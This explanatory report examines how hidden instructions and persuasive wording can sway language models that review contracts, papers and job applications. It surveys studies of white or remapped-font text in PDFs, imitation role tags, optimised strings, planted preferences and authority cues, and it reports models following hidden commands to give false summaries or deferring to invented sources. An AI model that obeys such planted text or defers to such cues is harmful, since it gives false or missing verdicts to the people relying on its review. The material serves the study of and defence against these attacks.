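# Prompt injection and manipulation of language model judgement in document review

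## How a language model reviews a document, and three views of the danger

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model acts on them as if they came from the people using it. The term dates from 2022, and much of the discussion concerns chatbots and web assistants. Prompt injection also matters in document review, which here means reading a text to answer set questions about it, score it or recommend a decision. Language models now review contracts, court filings, scientific papers, student work and job applications. The person who writes such a document often has a stake in the verdict. A job applicant can write for the software that ranks applicants, and a supplier for the software its customer uses to check the contract. Some of that writing gives the model direct instructions, while some only sets a tone or makes a claim. People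 who study the problem disagree about which kind is more worrying.

### From the file to the verdict

Suppose a company is about to subscribe to a software service and the supplier, the counterparty (the other side to the deal), has sent its contract. One question the company's lawyers ask is whether the supplier commits to measurable service levels, such as a guaranteed share of uptime. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, use this question to study attacks on contract review. The right answer is "true" if the contract sets measurable targets and "false" if it only describes the service in general terms. They chose the question partly because the answer varies between contracts and usually depends on a single clause.

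The contract typically arrives as a PDF, and the system first has to extract its text. Optical character recognition turns images of letters into characters. Many PDFs also contain a text layer, which software can read directly and which can differ from what a person sees on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with an algebra quiz. The printed page showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the text layer also contained a sixth problem. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, both solved the sixth problem, and Claude remarked that it was not on the printed page. Howard ran each assistant only once per version of the quiz, so the test doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that a model and a human reader can receive different text from the same file.

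How well a model can notice such a difference depends on the product. Anthropic gives its model Claude an image of each PDF page along with the extracted text. But according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the model processes only the text of PDFs between 101 and 1,000 pages, so it cannot compare the two.

The next step is to choose how much of the contract to show the model at once. A model's context is everything it receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the user's request and the document. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. ContractEval, a 2025 benchmark, puts the entire contract in the context. Other systems split the contract into chunks. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer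 IAIS built with a law firm to check the papers of companies up for sale. LEXI divides a long document into overlapping chunks of several pages, asks the model the questions about each chunk separately, and then calls the model once more to reconcile the answers.

A cheaper design adds a retrieval step, in which software picks out the chunks that look relevant and discards the rest. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, built one for the document-storage company Box. Their software scores each chunk by how closely its meaning matches the description of the question, and adds credit for names, dates and organisations of the sort the question calls for. Less text can work better. On a public set of contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 with 8,192 tokens of chunks chosen this way, against 0.77 with 64,000 tokens chosen by a simpler method. (The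 score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that were correct with the share of correct values that the system found.)

Retrieval selects text that matches the question, so a planted passage about service levels has a good chance of reaching the model when the question is about them. A system that reads every chunk may get "true" from the genuine clause on page 12 and "false" from a planted sentence on page 40, and then has to choose between them when it reconciles the answers.

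The question is usually short. In LEXI it consists of a name and a description of what to find. The model returns an answer, an explanation and word-for-word passages with page numbers, and it labels the answer as copied from the document, inferred from it, or not found. Its instructions are to report "not found" rather than guess. Software then searches the document for each quoted passage and highlights the ones it finds. This catches quotations that the model has invented, but it offers little protection against a planted sentence, because that sentence is in the document.

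In the last step, LEXI's lawyers confirm, correct or reject each answer, and only answers they have reviewed go into the final report. Hübers and colleagues tested the extraction step on only 41 answers, all of them correct, and did not test it against planted text. Heimann and colleagues recommend that systems that screen documents for tampering alert a lawyer rather than block the file, so that a person makes the decision.

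### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the operator's instructions and the counterparty's contract as one string of text. The prompt template in *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of open-source models in legal document review, is a simple example. It gives the document's text, then a statement about it, then a request to decide whether the document entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explained in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that when developers join several inputs into a single stream, the model cannot tell which part came from whom.

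Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker could type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers now send such input separately from the command, so the database doesn't execute it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent fix. David C points out that a database is built to treat commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

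The model must therefore infer the source of each passage unless it is marked. Chat systems mark it with role tags, which are labels around each stretch of text that identify it as coming from the operator, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool such as a web browser. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could not learn to rely on style. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The classifier gave text written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with no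 tags. The probability was again 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, so style affected the result more than the tags did.

The method needs access to a model's internals, so it does not cover closed commercial models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the model's measured confusion about roles, from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

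Engineers have tried stronger ways to mark untrusted text. Hines and colleagues transform the text so that every part of it shows where it came from. *ASIDE* (2025) works inside the model, rotating the numerical representations of data tokens so that the same words are represented differently as instructions and as data from the first layer onward. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates the common methods (delimiters, role labels, written warnings) as useful but not a hard security boundary.

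### Injection and priming

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than a model's user or operator places instructions in material the model is given to process. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept when companies were first connecting chatbots to search engines and email. The planted text is called the payload. A job applicant who adds a line to a CV telling the screening software to approve it has attempted an indirect injection, and the victim is the recruiter.

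That differs from a user's attempt to misuse a model, for instance by talking a chatbot out of its safety rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by the attacker's position. In a direct attack the attacker is the primary user and types into the system, while in an indirect attack the attacker is a third party who controls some resource the system will read, and the primary user is often the person harmed. A company checking a supplier's contract does not want to fool its own software, so monitoring or banning users would not help it.

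Other wording may influence a model without telling it to do anything. This report calls that semantic priming, a term from psychology, where it refers to the finding that people process a word faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. For example, they process *dog* faster after *cat* than after *table*. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. One standard test is the lexical decision task, in which a participant sees a string of letters and judges whether it is a word. The effect can be very small. In one experiment in *Revisiting novel word semantic priming*, participants took about 526 milliseconds after a familiar related word and 533 after an unrelated one.

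Psychologists explain the effect in several ways. The first word may automatically activate related words in memory, or people may anticipate what comes next. People may also notice how the two words are related after recognising the second, which makes them more likely to answer "word".

In document review, semantic priming means wording that predisposes a model towards an answer without instructing it. The term is used by analogy with psychology, where researchers measure how quickly people recognise a word. In document review, the outcome of interest is a changed verdict, and the analogy doesn't require a model's memory to work like a person's. The closest psychological account is the one in which a relation between words biases a yes-or-no response, although that response is only about whether some letters spell a word. The psychology also provides less support than the borrowed name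 might suggest. Priming between single words is well established, but from 2012 onward researchers failed to reproduce several broader claims that primes influence people's behaviour. Only experiments on models can settle whether wording changes their verdicts.

Several kinds of wording are suspected of swaying a model's judgement. An authority cue is a statement that an expert, court, counsel or earlier reviewer has already reached a conclusion. Framing presents the same facts in words that favour one side. A scope claim is a false statement that a matter is already settled or lies outside the review, and it is close to injection. Heimann and colleagues treat scope claims as a separate class of attack because they encourage the reader to defer but contain no instruction.

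### Why review is a special case

An assistant booking a flight can ignore every command it finds on a web page and still book the flight. A model reviewing a contract can't ignore the commands in it, because contracts consist largely of commands: a party shall do something, one clause prevails over another, a schedule replaces a term in the main text. Each of these has to affect the model's answer for it to be correct. In contract review, as Heimann and colleagues put it, "the untrusted text *is* the task input". They add that contracts may also contain legitimate directions to AI reviewers, so even a sentence addressed to the software doesn't prove bad faith.

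The document should settle what the contract provides, but not how the review proceeds. The 2026 survey of vulnerabilities describes a mature solution in similar terms, as a model that reads untrusted content for information but whose goals and permissions that content cannot alter. This would provide most of what is needed for the flight-booking assistant, but not enough for a reviewer. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still treat as true a false sentence reporting that both sides' lawyers found no service-level commitments, because that sentence is information.

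Howard's quiz shows a mild form of the same difficulty. The text layer also held requests addressed to AI systems, including one to identify the model and one to produce a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied, and Codex wrote that it was treating such notes as content, not instructions. Both still solved the sixth problem, which looked like part of the quiz they had been asked to work on.

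### Changed answers and unauthorised actions

A manipulated reviewing model can give a wrong answer, such as reporting no measurable commitment when the contract guarantees 99.9% uptime. It can also give a missing answer, by returning a blank, reporting that the contract doesn't address the subject, or dropping the subject from its summary. Greshake and colleagues listed both dangers in 2023, as false summaries and hidden facts, and warned that people are more exposed when the source is long or otherwise hard to check.

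Models can wrongly report that a contract has no relevant clause even without an attack. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave whole contracts to 19 models and told them to reply "no related clause" if they found nothing relevant. Four proprietary models of mid-2025 gave that reply wrongly at rates between 1.1% and 7.2%, and the worst open-source model reached 30.6%. Liu and colleagues define the rate as a share of all test cases, but the highest figure makes sense only as a share of the roughly 30% of cases in which a relevant clause existed. A lawyer who sees a blank can therefore explain it without suspecting an attack. The lawyer also has no quoted passage to check, so the only sure test is to read the contract.

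Unauthorised action is a different kind of harm. It arises when the model is an agent, meaning that software acts on its output by sending email, running code or moving files. NIST notes that an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run arbitrary code or leak data. A designer can limit this damage by limiting the agent's powers. David C relays the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This does not protect the model's judgement, because a review model with no tools can still answer "false" when asked whether a contract full of guarantees contains any, and a person may then sign it. From here on, this report deals with wrong and missing answers, and discusses studies of agents only where they bear on judgement.

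### Three views

Some hold that planted instructions are the main danger, because models still cannot reliably identify the source of an instruction, and one hidden sentence may decide a review. Others think ordinary persuasive wording is the greater danger. It doesn't need to be hidden, and it is hard to forbid or filter because it resembles the advocacy that honest authors write. Still others believe that careful design around current models can contain both dangers.

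One person can hold parts of several views. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, which fits the first view, but also recommends designing the surrounding system to reduce the risk, which is a large part of the third.

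## The view that planted instructions are the main danger

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, is a prominent supporter of the first view. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is the top entry in its list of risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2024). The entry covers files as well as chat messages, and OWASP notes that an injection can work even when people can't see it, as long as the model reads it. In one scenario, a CV contains planted instructions and the screening model recommends the candidate regardless of the rest of the CV. Another scenario has no attacker. An employer puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written with AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a model to improve a CV.

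OWASP (2026) kept prompt injection in first place in the new edition of its top ten, published in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, security practitioners put it there, and a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or usually failed. In document review, attacks may also go unreported because a recruiter who receives a bad recommendation has no stolen data to report and may never learn that anything went wrong. The incident record can't show how serious the danger is, so the case for this view depends mostly on how the attack works.

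### From planted text to a changed verdict

The attacker controls only the document. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest author in scientific peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication. The author can change the paper's text and figures, but not the reviewing model or its instructions.

The author doesn't need to know the reviewer's instructions to the model either. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) argue that an author can guess them, because anyone who gives a paper to a model for review will ask for a review, and will probably use a popular free service that accepts PDFs. To test this, they asked researchers at four European universities what they would type. Only four people replied, with requests ranging from 130 words to more than 1,000. Most of the planted texts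 they then tried on OpenAI's GPT-4o had some effect under all four requests, though some worked much better under one request than another.

Next, the reviewer's software extracts the document's text, including text that no person sees, and passes it to the model, which may treat part of it as a request. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer running a stranger's program. In early 2023, the chatbot Bing Chat could read the open web page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and Bing Chat followed them, giving false summaries on command. They warned that this could matter most where people use such systems to support medical, financial or legal decisions.

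In the demonstrations, the planted text often had to state only a goal, and the model generated the steps to pursue it. Bing Chat would end the conversation when a user typed forbidden prompts, but it followed the same prompts when they came from a web page. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Earlier attacks on machine learning typically required algorithms and technical skill, while this one required only a few sentences of English. Greshake and colleagues thought this ease would give attackers a practical incentive to use it.

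These were demonstrations on 2023 products, with sample outputs but no success rates. One of them, against a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on a long contract today.

The last step is the changed output, which may look normal. Zhao and colleagues point out that a manipulated review can be polite, harmless and "fraudulently positive". A filter for dangerous or offensive content would not flag such a review.

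### How a page and its text layer come apart

A PDF contains commands for drawing characters at particular places on a page. Extraction software collects the characters and may not check whether a person could see them. According to *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of how to detect hidden text, the most common trick is to match the text's colour to the background, such as white on white. An author can also make the text tiny or fully transparent, place it outside the visible area of the page, or put it on a layer that the PDF reader doesn't display.

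A file also carries metadata, such as a title and keywords, which is not part of the page. Some systems pass this metadata to the model along with the body. *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists metadata and footnotes among the places in an uploaded file that can contain an instruction.

Remapped fonts are harder to notice. A font links each character code in the file to a glyph, the shape that appears on the page. The code for the letter A normally draws an A, but an altered font can make it draw something else. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used this method to test 12 models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. A person saw an ordinary phrase about copyright at the top of each paper, while the extraction software produced an instruction to the reviewer. They preferred this method to white type, which leaves a suspicious gap on the page.

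The text that software extracts can also differ from the page the user inspected without any hidden message. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) is about this broader problem. For example, a PDF can store words in a different order from the one on the page. In a contract, that might attach an uptime figure to the wrong service.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) locates the weakness in the ingestion layer, the software that converts a file before the model reads it. Once that software has reduced the page to plain text, the model can't tell that a sentence was white or one point high, and reads it like any other. The formatting therefore hides the sentence only from human readers, and if nobody reads page 40, the author doesn't need to hide a sentence there.

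Giving the model images of the pages would expose some of these tricks, but images can contain instructions too. Zhao and colleagues tested papers with an added figure containing text addressed to the reviewing model.

### What the planted text asks for

A model can detect a hidden instruction without following it. In one of their first tests, Collu and colleagues hid a command in two papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. GPT-4o answered yes when they asked whether the text contained a hidden instruction. But when they asked for a review, it listed weaknesses as usual, although the command prohibited this.

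That command was one of the bluntest kind, which tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. Such commands might work because a model can't be sure who wrote which part of its context, and in an ordinary conversation a later instruction often replaces an earlier one. People found several of them in research papers posted online in 2025. Collu and colleagues tested five of these on GPT-4o and found no measurable effect on its ratings. They suspect the commands failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and nothing marked them as coming from the user.

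That evidence isn't enough to dismiss this class of attack. Li and colleagues placed a very similar command at the start of each paper and found that it still raised many ratings from newer models, though the effect differed sharply between model families. The two studies used different models, papers and methods of concealment, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

Another class of planted text is disguised as something outside the document, such as a message from the system's operator or a new request from the user. Role tags are supposed to prevent this confusion, but an author can type something that resembles a tag. Collu and colleagues tested their planted text with and without imitation tags. In one test, they instructed the model to use certain unusual characters in its review. Removing the tags reduced GPT-4o's compliance from 90% to 0% of reviews of one paper and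 from 95% to 5% of reviews of another, with 40 reviews of each paper. The tags had to suit the model, and those that worked on GPT-4o did poorly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Text in a document can also imitate the output of an earlier stage of the review. A system such as LEXI, which reconciles answers from separate chunks, could mistake a passage written in the format of those answers for a real one. This is an extrapolation from evidence on imitation tags, since Collu and colleagues tested single requests to chatbots, not multi-stage systems.

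In the third class, the planted text adds a preference about how the model should do its job, such as which result the user would like. The model can satisfy this request and still write the review, so there is no conflict with the reviewer. Collu and colleagues had little success when they simply told models not to write a review, but planted preferences for acceptance raised the ratings given by every model they tried them on.

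Another of their tests suggests that planted instructions work better when they fit the document. They asked GPT-4o to mention an unrelated theorem in its reviews. It did so in 80% of its reviews of one strongly theoretical paper, but in only 3% of its reviews of a paper without much theory. An attacker who knows the subject could presumably use this. In contract review, a planted request that resembles part of the lawyer's question may work better than one that departs from it.

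Single cases are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues added a set of rules to a manuscript's appendix, the most important of which described the paper as a breakthrough that deserved acceptance. ChatGPT-4o recommended a strong accept and gave it five stars. But Chang and colleagues reported no review of the manuscript without the rules. Some of the praise may have been unrelated to the attack, since Collu and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated even unaltered rejected papers at about 8 out of 10.

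### Three motives

Some people who plant instructions want something other than a better mark. Collu and colleagues describe three motives, all involving a reviewer they call "honest-but-lazy", who wants to be fair but doesn't want to spend the time, and so uploads the paper to a language model and relies on what it writes.

The obvious motive for planting instructions is to win approval. The author wants the model to overlook weaknesses, give high scores or recommend acceptance, and a lazy reviewer then passes the result on in good faith.

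Other authors may want the model to refuse, because some conferences forbid reviewers to give papers to language models and these authors suspect that reviewers will do so anyway. A direct order not to review rarely worked, so Collu and colleagues planted a statement that triggered the model's safety training, and the model responded with concern for the user's welfare instead of a review. GPT-4o failed to produce a review in all 1,040 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed in all 40 attempts after the researchers tailored the text to it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 35% of attempts.

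The remaining motive is to detect that a reviewer used a model. The author plants text telling the model to leave a sign in the review, then looks for that sign. The unusual characters appeared in 78% of GPT-4o's reviews and the irrelevant theorem in 35%, with 1,040 reviews in each case. Neither appeared in any review of an unmodified paper, so there were no false positives in this experiment. A missing sign was weak evidence that the reviewer hadn't used a model, especially with the theorem. The employer in OWASP's scenario also wants to detect model use.

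A hidden instruction therefore does not prove that its author wanted to cheat. The motive may not matter much to the person relying on the output, because a review that mentions an irrelevant theorem contains a false statement whatever the reason for it. The refusal motive also applies to contracts, where a supplier might gain if the software gives no answer about an awkward clause.

### Optimised strings

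The planted texts described so far are sentences that a person could write. For a time, researchers gave much of their attention to strings that a computer finds by trial and error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* that handwritten attacks relied too much on the writer's intuition and often failed when the user's request changed.

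Liu and colleagues' method starts with a sentence that the attacker wants the model to produce. The model assigns a probability to that sentence, given the user's request, the document and the planted string. The attacker's program estimates how replacing each token in the string would change that probability, tries some of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this many times. Because a document's author doesn't know what the user will ask, the program adds up the results over several requests and documents, looking for one string that works on all of them. Using five training examples, the researchers reported an average success rate of 50% across seven tasks, including summarising text and detecting spam. They attacked only Llama 2 7B, a small open model released in 2023.

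The calculation needs access to the model's internals, which someone writing a contract or CV doesn't have for a closed commercial system. An attacker could optimise the string on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Zhao and colleagues use optimised strings to study this transfer and to test how badly a reviewing model could fail. They call plainly written injection the more directly usable threat. Their program optimised the string to make the model begin a review in the standard format. It didn't aim for a high score, but the score rose because the model then made fewer criticisms.

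Researchers still test the method. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for injection in long documents, includes strings fitted to one document and reusable strings that join a document to the planted instruction. In the long run, such strings may matter most to people who evaluate defences. Liu and colleagues found that their attack still worked against defences that earlier studies had reported as effective, which suggests that testing a defence only with handwritten attacks can make it look better than it is.

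### Will better models learn to ignore it?

One could object that these problems only reflect immature technology. Developers can train models to ignore instructions in documents, and there is evidence that this training helps. Ye and colleagues asked AI agents to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a secret file. The command succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model they tested except gpt-oss-20b, which had a 26% success rate.

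Ye and colleagues reply that a model can resist such a command for two reasons. It may recognise that the command came from a web page and has no authority, in which case the wording makes no difference. Or it may recognise a familiar attack, in which case new wording may get through. They think current models mostly do the latter. When they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

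Much of the attack's success depended on the style of the imitation reasoning. In a related test with harmful requests, the researchers had another model rewrite that reasoning to keep the argument but remove its characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

Ye and colleagues also ran their role classifier on four open models, using 200 real conversations in which they labelled the users' messages as tool output. The classifier still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user. Stating in plain words that a passage came from the user also raised the classifier's probability that it did. They conclude that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one".

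This is the strongest argument for the first view, because an author controls the form of a document. If a developer trains a model to distrust one style of planted text, an author can try another. Such training can also make a model too suspicious. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained to suspect every request to upload a file will suspect legitimate ones too. The problem would be worse in contract review, where the clauses themselves are commands.

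Greater ability doesn't necessarily help either. Collu and colleagues repeated their tests on two papers with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It mentioned the irrelevant theorem in 99% of reviews, while GPT-4o did so in 5% of reviews of one paper and 65% of the other. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model may pay closer attention to everything in the document, including what the author planted there.

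The reply has limits. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they leave larger models to future work. Their attacks sought harmful answers or stolen files, not a changed verdict on a document. The low success of ordinary commands also shows that recognising familiar attacks can stop many of them, even if the model misidentifies where text comes from. This may stop fewer attacks in document review, because a request for a favourable review doesn't look dangerous in the way a request to upload secrets does. The weakness in how today's models represent their sources may also not be permanent. Ye and colleagues treat the design of models with clearer internal boundaries as an open research question.

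## The view that ordinary persuasive wording is the greater danger

A model that never obeyed a planted instruction might still be swayed by a supplier's statement that its limit on liability is standard in the industry. That statement is lawful and visible, and it contains no instruction.

Robert Nogacki, a Polish attorney, has made the fullest case that ordinary persuasive wording is the greater danger in contracts. He proposed the term "contractual steganography" in December 2025 and revised his account in 2026 in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing*, published on the website of his law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. Steganography means concealing that a message exists, for example by hiding one picture inside another. Nogacki applies the word to contract language that anyone can see and understand, but that a drafter has chosen in order to distort a model's review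 without making a human reader suspicious.

The argument depends on people and models reading differently. An experienced negotiator skips phrases like "in accordance with generally accepted practice", because every drafter considers their own terms reasonable. A model processes those words along with the rest. Nogacki writes that "Boredom is the new white ink". The model's explanation may not reveal the influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels describing a text as recent or as an expert's work shifted model judges' verdicts, but the judges' written reasons hardly ever mentioned the labels.

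### The four rungs

Nogacki ranks the ways of manipulating a reviewing model in levels. The lowest level is a hidden command, and the next is a hidden preference for a certain result. Both are forms of indirect prompt injection, and a search of the file's text layer can expose them.

The open preference is a visible sentence about how to read a clause, such as a statement that anyone interpreting the clause should recognise it as a standard way of sharing risk. A lawyer would see this as decorative wording. Nogacki suspects that a model may treat it as an addition to its task, because hidden preferences worked where hidden commands failed in experiments by Collu and colleagues. But those hidden preferences carried imitation role tags, which a contract clause lacks. Nogacki calls the open preference a hypothesis that nobody has tested in a controlled experiment.

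The open signal, at the top of the ladder, only makes a clause look better, without stating a command or a preference. It corresponds to semantic priming as defined earlier. Nogacki thinks that manipulation becomes harder to detect and punish with each step up the ladder, and that contracts are exposed mainly to open preferences and open signals.

### What an open signal looks like

Suppose the customer's lawyers ask their software whether the supplier's limit on liability is reasonable. The supplier could try to influence the answer in several ways.

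One is a decorative citation: "The Supplier's total liability is limited to two months' fees, consistent with section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts." The Restatement is an influential summary of American contract law. Nogacki's example, section 205, concerns good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, not limits on liability. A lawyer would know this or look it up. Nogacki says a model won't check, which is too strong, since a model may have been trained on text about a well-known section or have a search tool. He has better grounds for thinking that models check whether a citation is relevant less reliably than whether it exists. He cites a 2026 test by Apurv Verma in which models caught almost all citations to non-existent cases but missed many that gave the wrong page.

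Another kind of persuasive wording appeals to market consensus, such as "This limit reflects generally accepted practice in agreements of this type." A lawyer would read this as a claim about the market that creates no right or duty, and would test it by comparing the figure with other deals. A model that sees only this contract can't make that comparison, and the clause gives it a ready answer to the lawyers' question. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of biases in model judges, lists phrases such as "experts believe", famous names and cited literature as things a judge may rely on too much.

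The supplier could also assert that "the parties are experienced businesses that negotiated this limit at arm's length." A lawyer may take this seriously, because in many legal systems such facts affect whether a clause is enforceable. But the lawyer can ask the client whether any negotiation took place. The model usually has only the document, so it may accept the assertion as fact.

A drafter could influence a model through a clause's length and the position of its terms, without using any particular phrase. The clause might open with "The Supplier values fair and lasting relationships with its customers", describe the handling of complaints for ten lines, and state the limit somewhere in the middle. A lawyer would look for the number, but a model might treat the extra detail as a sign of care, or give less weight to a number surrounded by so much other text.

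Nogacki expects this to change the judgement of a borderline clause, such as a limit that is slightly too low, but not of a grossly unfair one. He also thinks the result depends on what the lawyers ask. A request to assess a contract's risks invites a general impression, while a request to list every event in which the buyer can't recover the price has an answer that someone can check against the text. The answer to the question about measurable uptime can also be checked this way, so praise for the supplier's service should affect it less than the answer to a question about fairness.

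### Learned associations between style and quality

Developers train models partly on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to a question, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they chose. If the chosen answers often cited sources, a model might learn to treat any citation as a sign of quality. Nogacki takes this explanation from earlier research on model judges.

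The direct evidence for this view is mixed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed researchers' choices within 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources, but they were less likely to choose an answer with more citations overall. Four open models judged the same pairs. All favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but none reliably favoured answers with more citations, and one strongly favoured answers with fewer.

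In a smaller test, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists of some answers by changing dates or shuffling the words in titles. The models became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose those answers, although they couldn't open any of the sources. So the appearance of a reference affects model judges, but adding one won't necessarily improve a clause's rating.

An invented citation might even backfire. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false statements with citations attached. Invented citations made every model more likely to deny true statements. Three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, also made fewer errors on false statements with invented citations. In those models the citation seems to have counted against the statement, the opposite of what a drafter would want. Three others made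 more errors on false statements. The effects were smallest for legal claims, and the prestige of the cited publication made no consistent difference.

The evidence is better for learned associations with other features of style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, then asked people and models to choose between the versions. The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the majority of people in about 40% of cases. The researchers defined vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, which also describes much consensus language in contracts.

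Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible origin of models' bias towards jargon in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and a model could learn from this slight preference to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Retraining on examples that penalised the exaggerated features reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

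Other findings suggest that style may matter less. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that models trained to predict human preferences relied less on style as model size and training data increased. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), a paragraph's readability and range of vocabulary didn't predict whether it would convince a model. For most models, its similarity to the question was a better predictor. If that holds for contracts, a drafter would gain more by addressing the reviewer's likely question than by using learned language.

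### Deference to stated views

Models also tend to agree with their users' stated views, even mistaken ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Nogacki says it is his own inference that a model will also defer to a contract's author, who is not the user. Recent experiments partly support him.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, added a claim endorsing a wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models followed such claims whoever made them. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, had the most influence, while a neutral third party had less than the user. By analogy, a supplier's bare assertion may have little influence, but more if it cites a court or outside counsel. But a supplier isn't a neutral third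 party, and a model that took account of the supplier's interest might discount the assertion in either case.

Citing a credible source can have a very large effect. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a verified source supported a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before.

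Kumar and Chopra also tested whether trusting a source and agreeing with a user are the same tendency. They located a pattern in the model's internal activity for each and removed it. In the open model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points, but agreement with a wrong user by only 17 points. A developer could therefore train a model not to flatter its user and still leave it too trusting of a document that claims outside approval.

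*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that a stated opinion enters the model's processing several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases the retrieval. All these experiments concern users' opinions or explicit claims about the answer, so their results apply better to a false statement that counsel has approved a clause than to a phrase like "a balanced allocation of risk".

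Experiments on priming in the psychologist's sense provide even weaker evidence about verdicts. In *ImplicitMemBench*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models either an evocative passage or a neutral technical one, then unrelated material, and then a creative task such as inventing a name. They measured how much the passage's theme influenced the result. A theme that influences an invented name may have no effect on a judgement about a liability clause.

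### Uneven use of long documents

Nogacki also cites research showing that models use information at the beginning and end of a long context better than they use information in the middle. In another study he cites, inserting descriptions of beautiful scenery between a legal question and the facts lowered the models' accuracy. The researchers predicted that filler on the same topic would do more harm, and Nogacki points out that contracts are full of such filler.

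This explains how a model might overlook a harsh term, but not why it would form a favourable opinion. A long clause could make the model miss the supplier's praise as easily as the limit on liability. A drafter also can't be sure where a clause will appear in the context if the customer's system splits the contract into chunks or retrieves only some passages.

Nogacki originally went further, arguing that every reassuring phrase mathematically reduced the attention left for signs of risk. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes when a model processes another, and he based his argument on the fact that the attention weights add up to a fixed total. He now says he overstated this. A model calculates the weights separately for each token and in many parallel units, so the fixed total doesn't determine which way an answer will err.

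He has also withdrawn the claim that a law firm using Gemini would receive more optimistic reviews than one using Claude. The study he had relied on measured how well safety filters resisted harmful requests, not how well models analysed documents, and the Gemini model it tested was the lightweight 2.5 Flash. He now thinks a model can resist commands well and still rely too heavily on footnotes.

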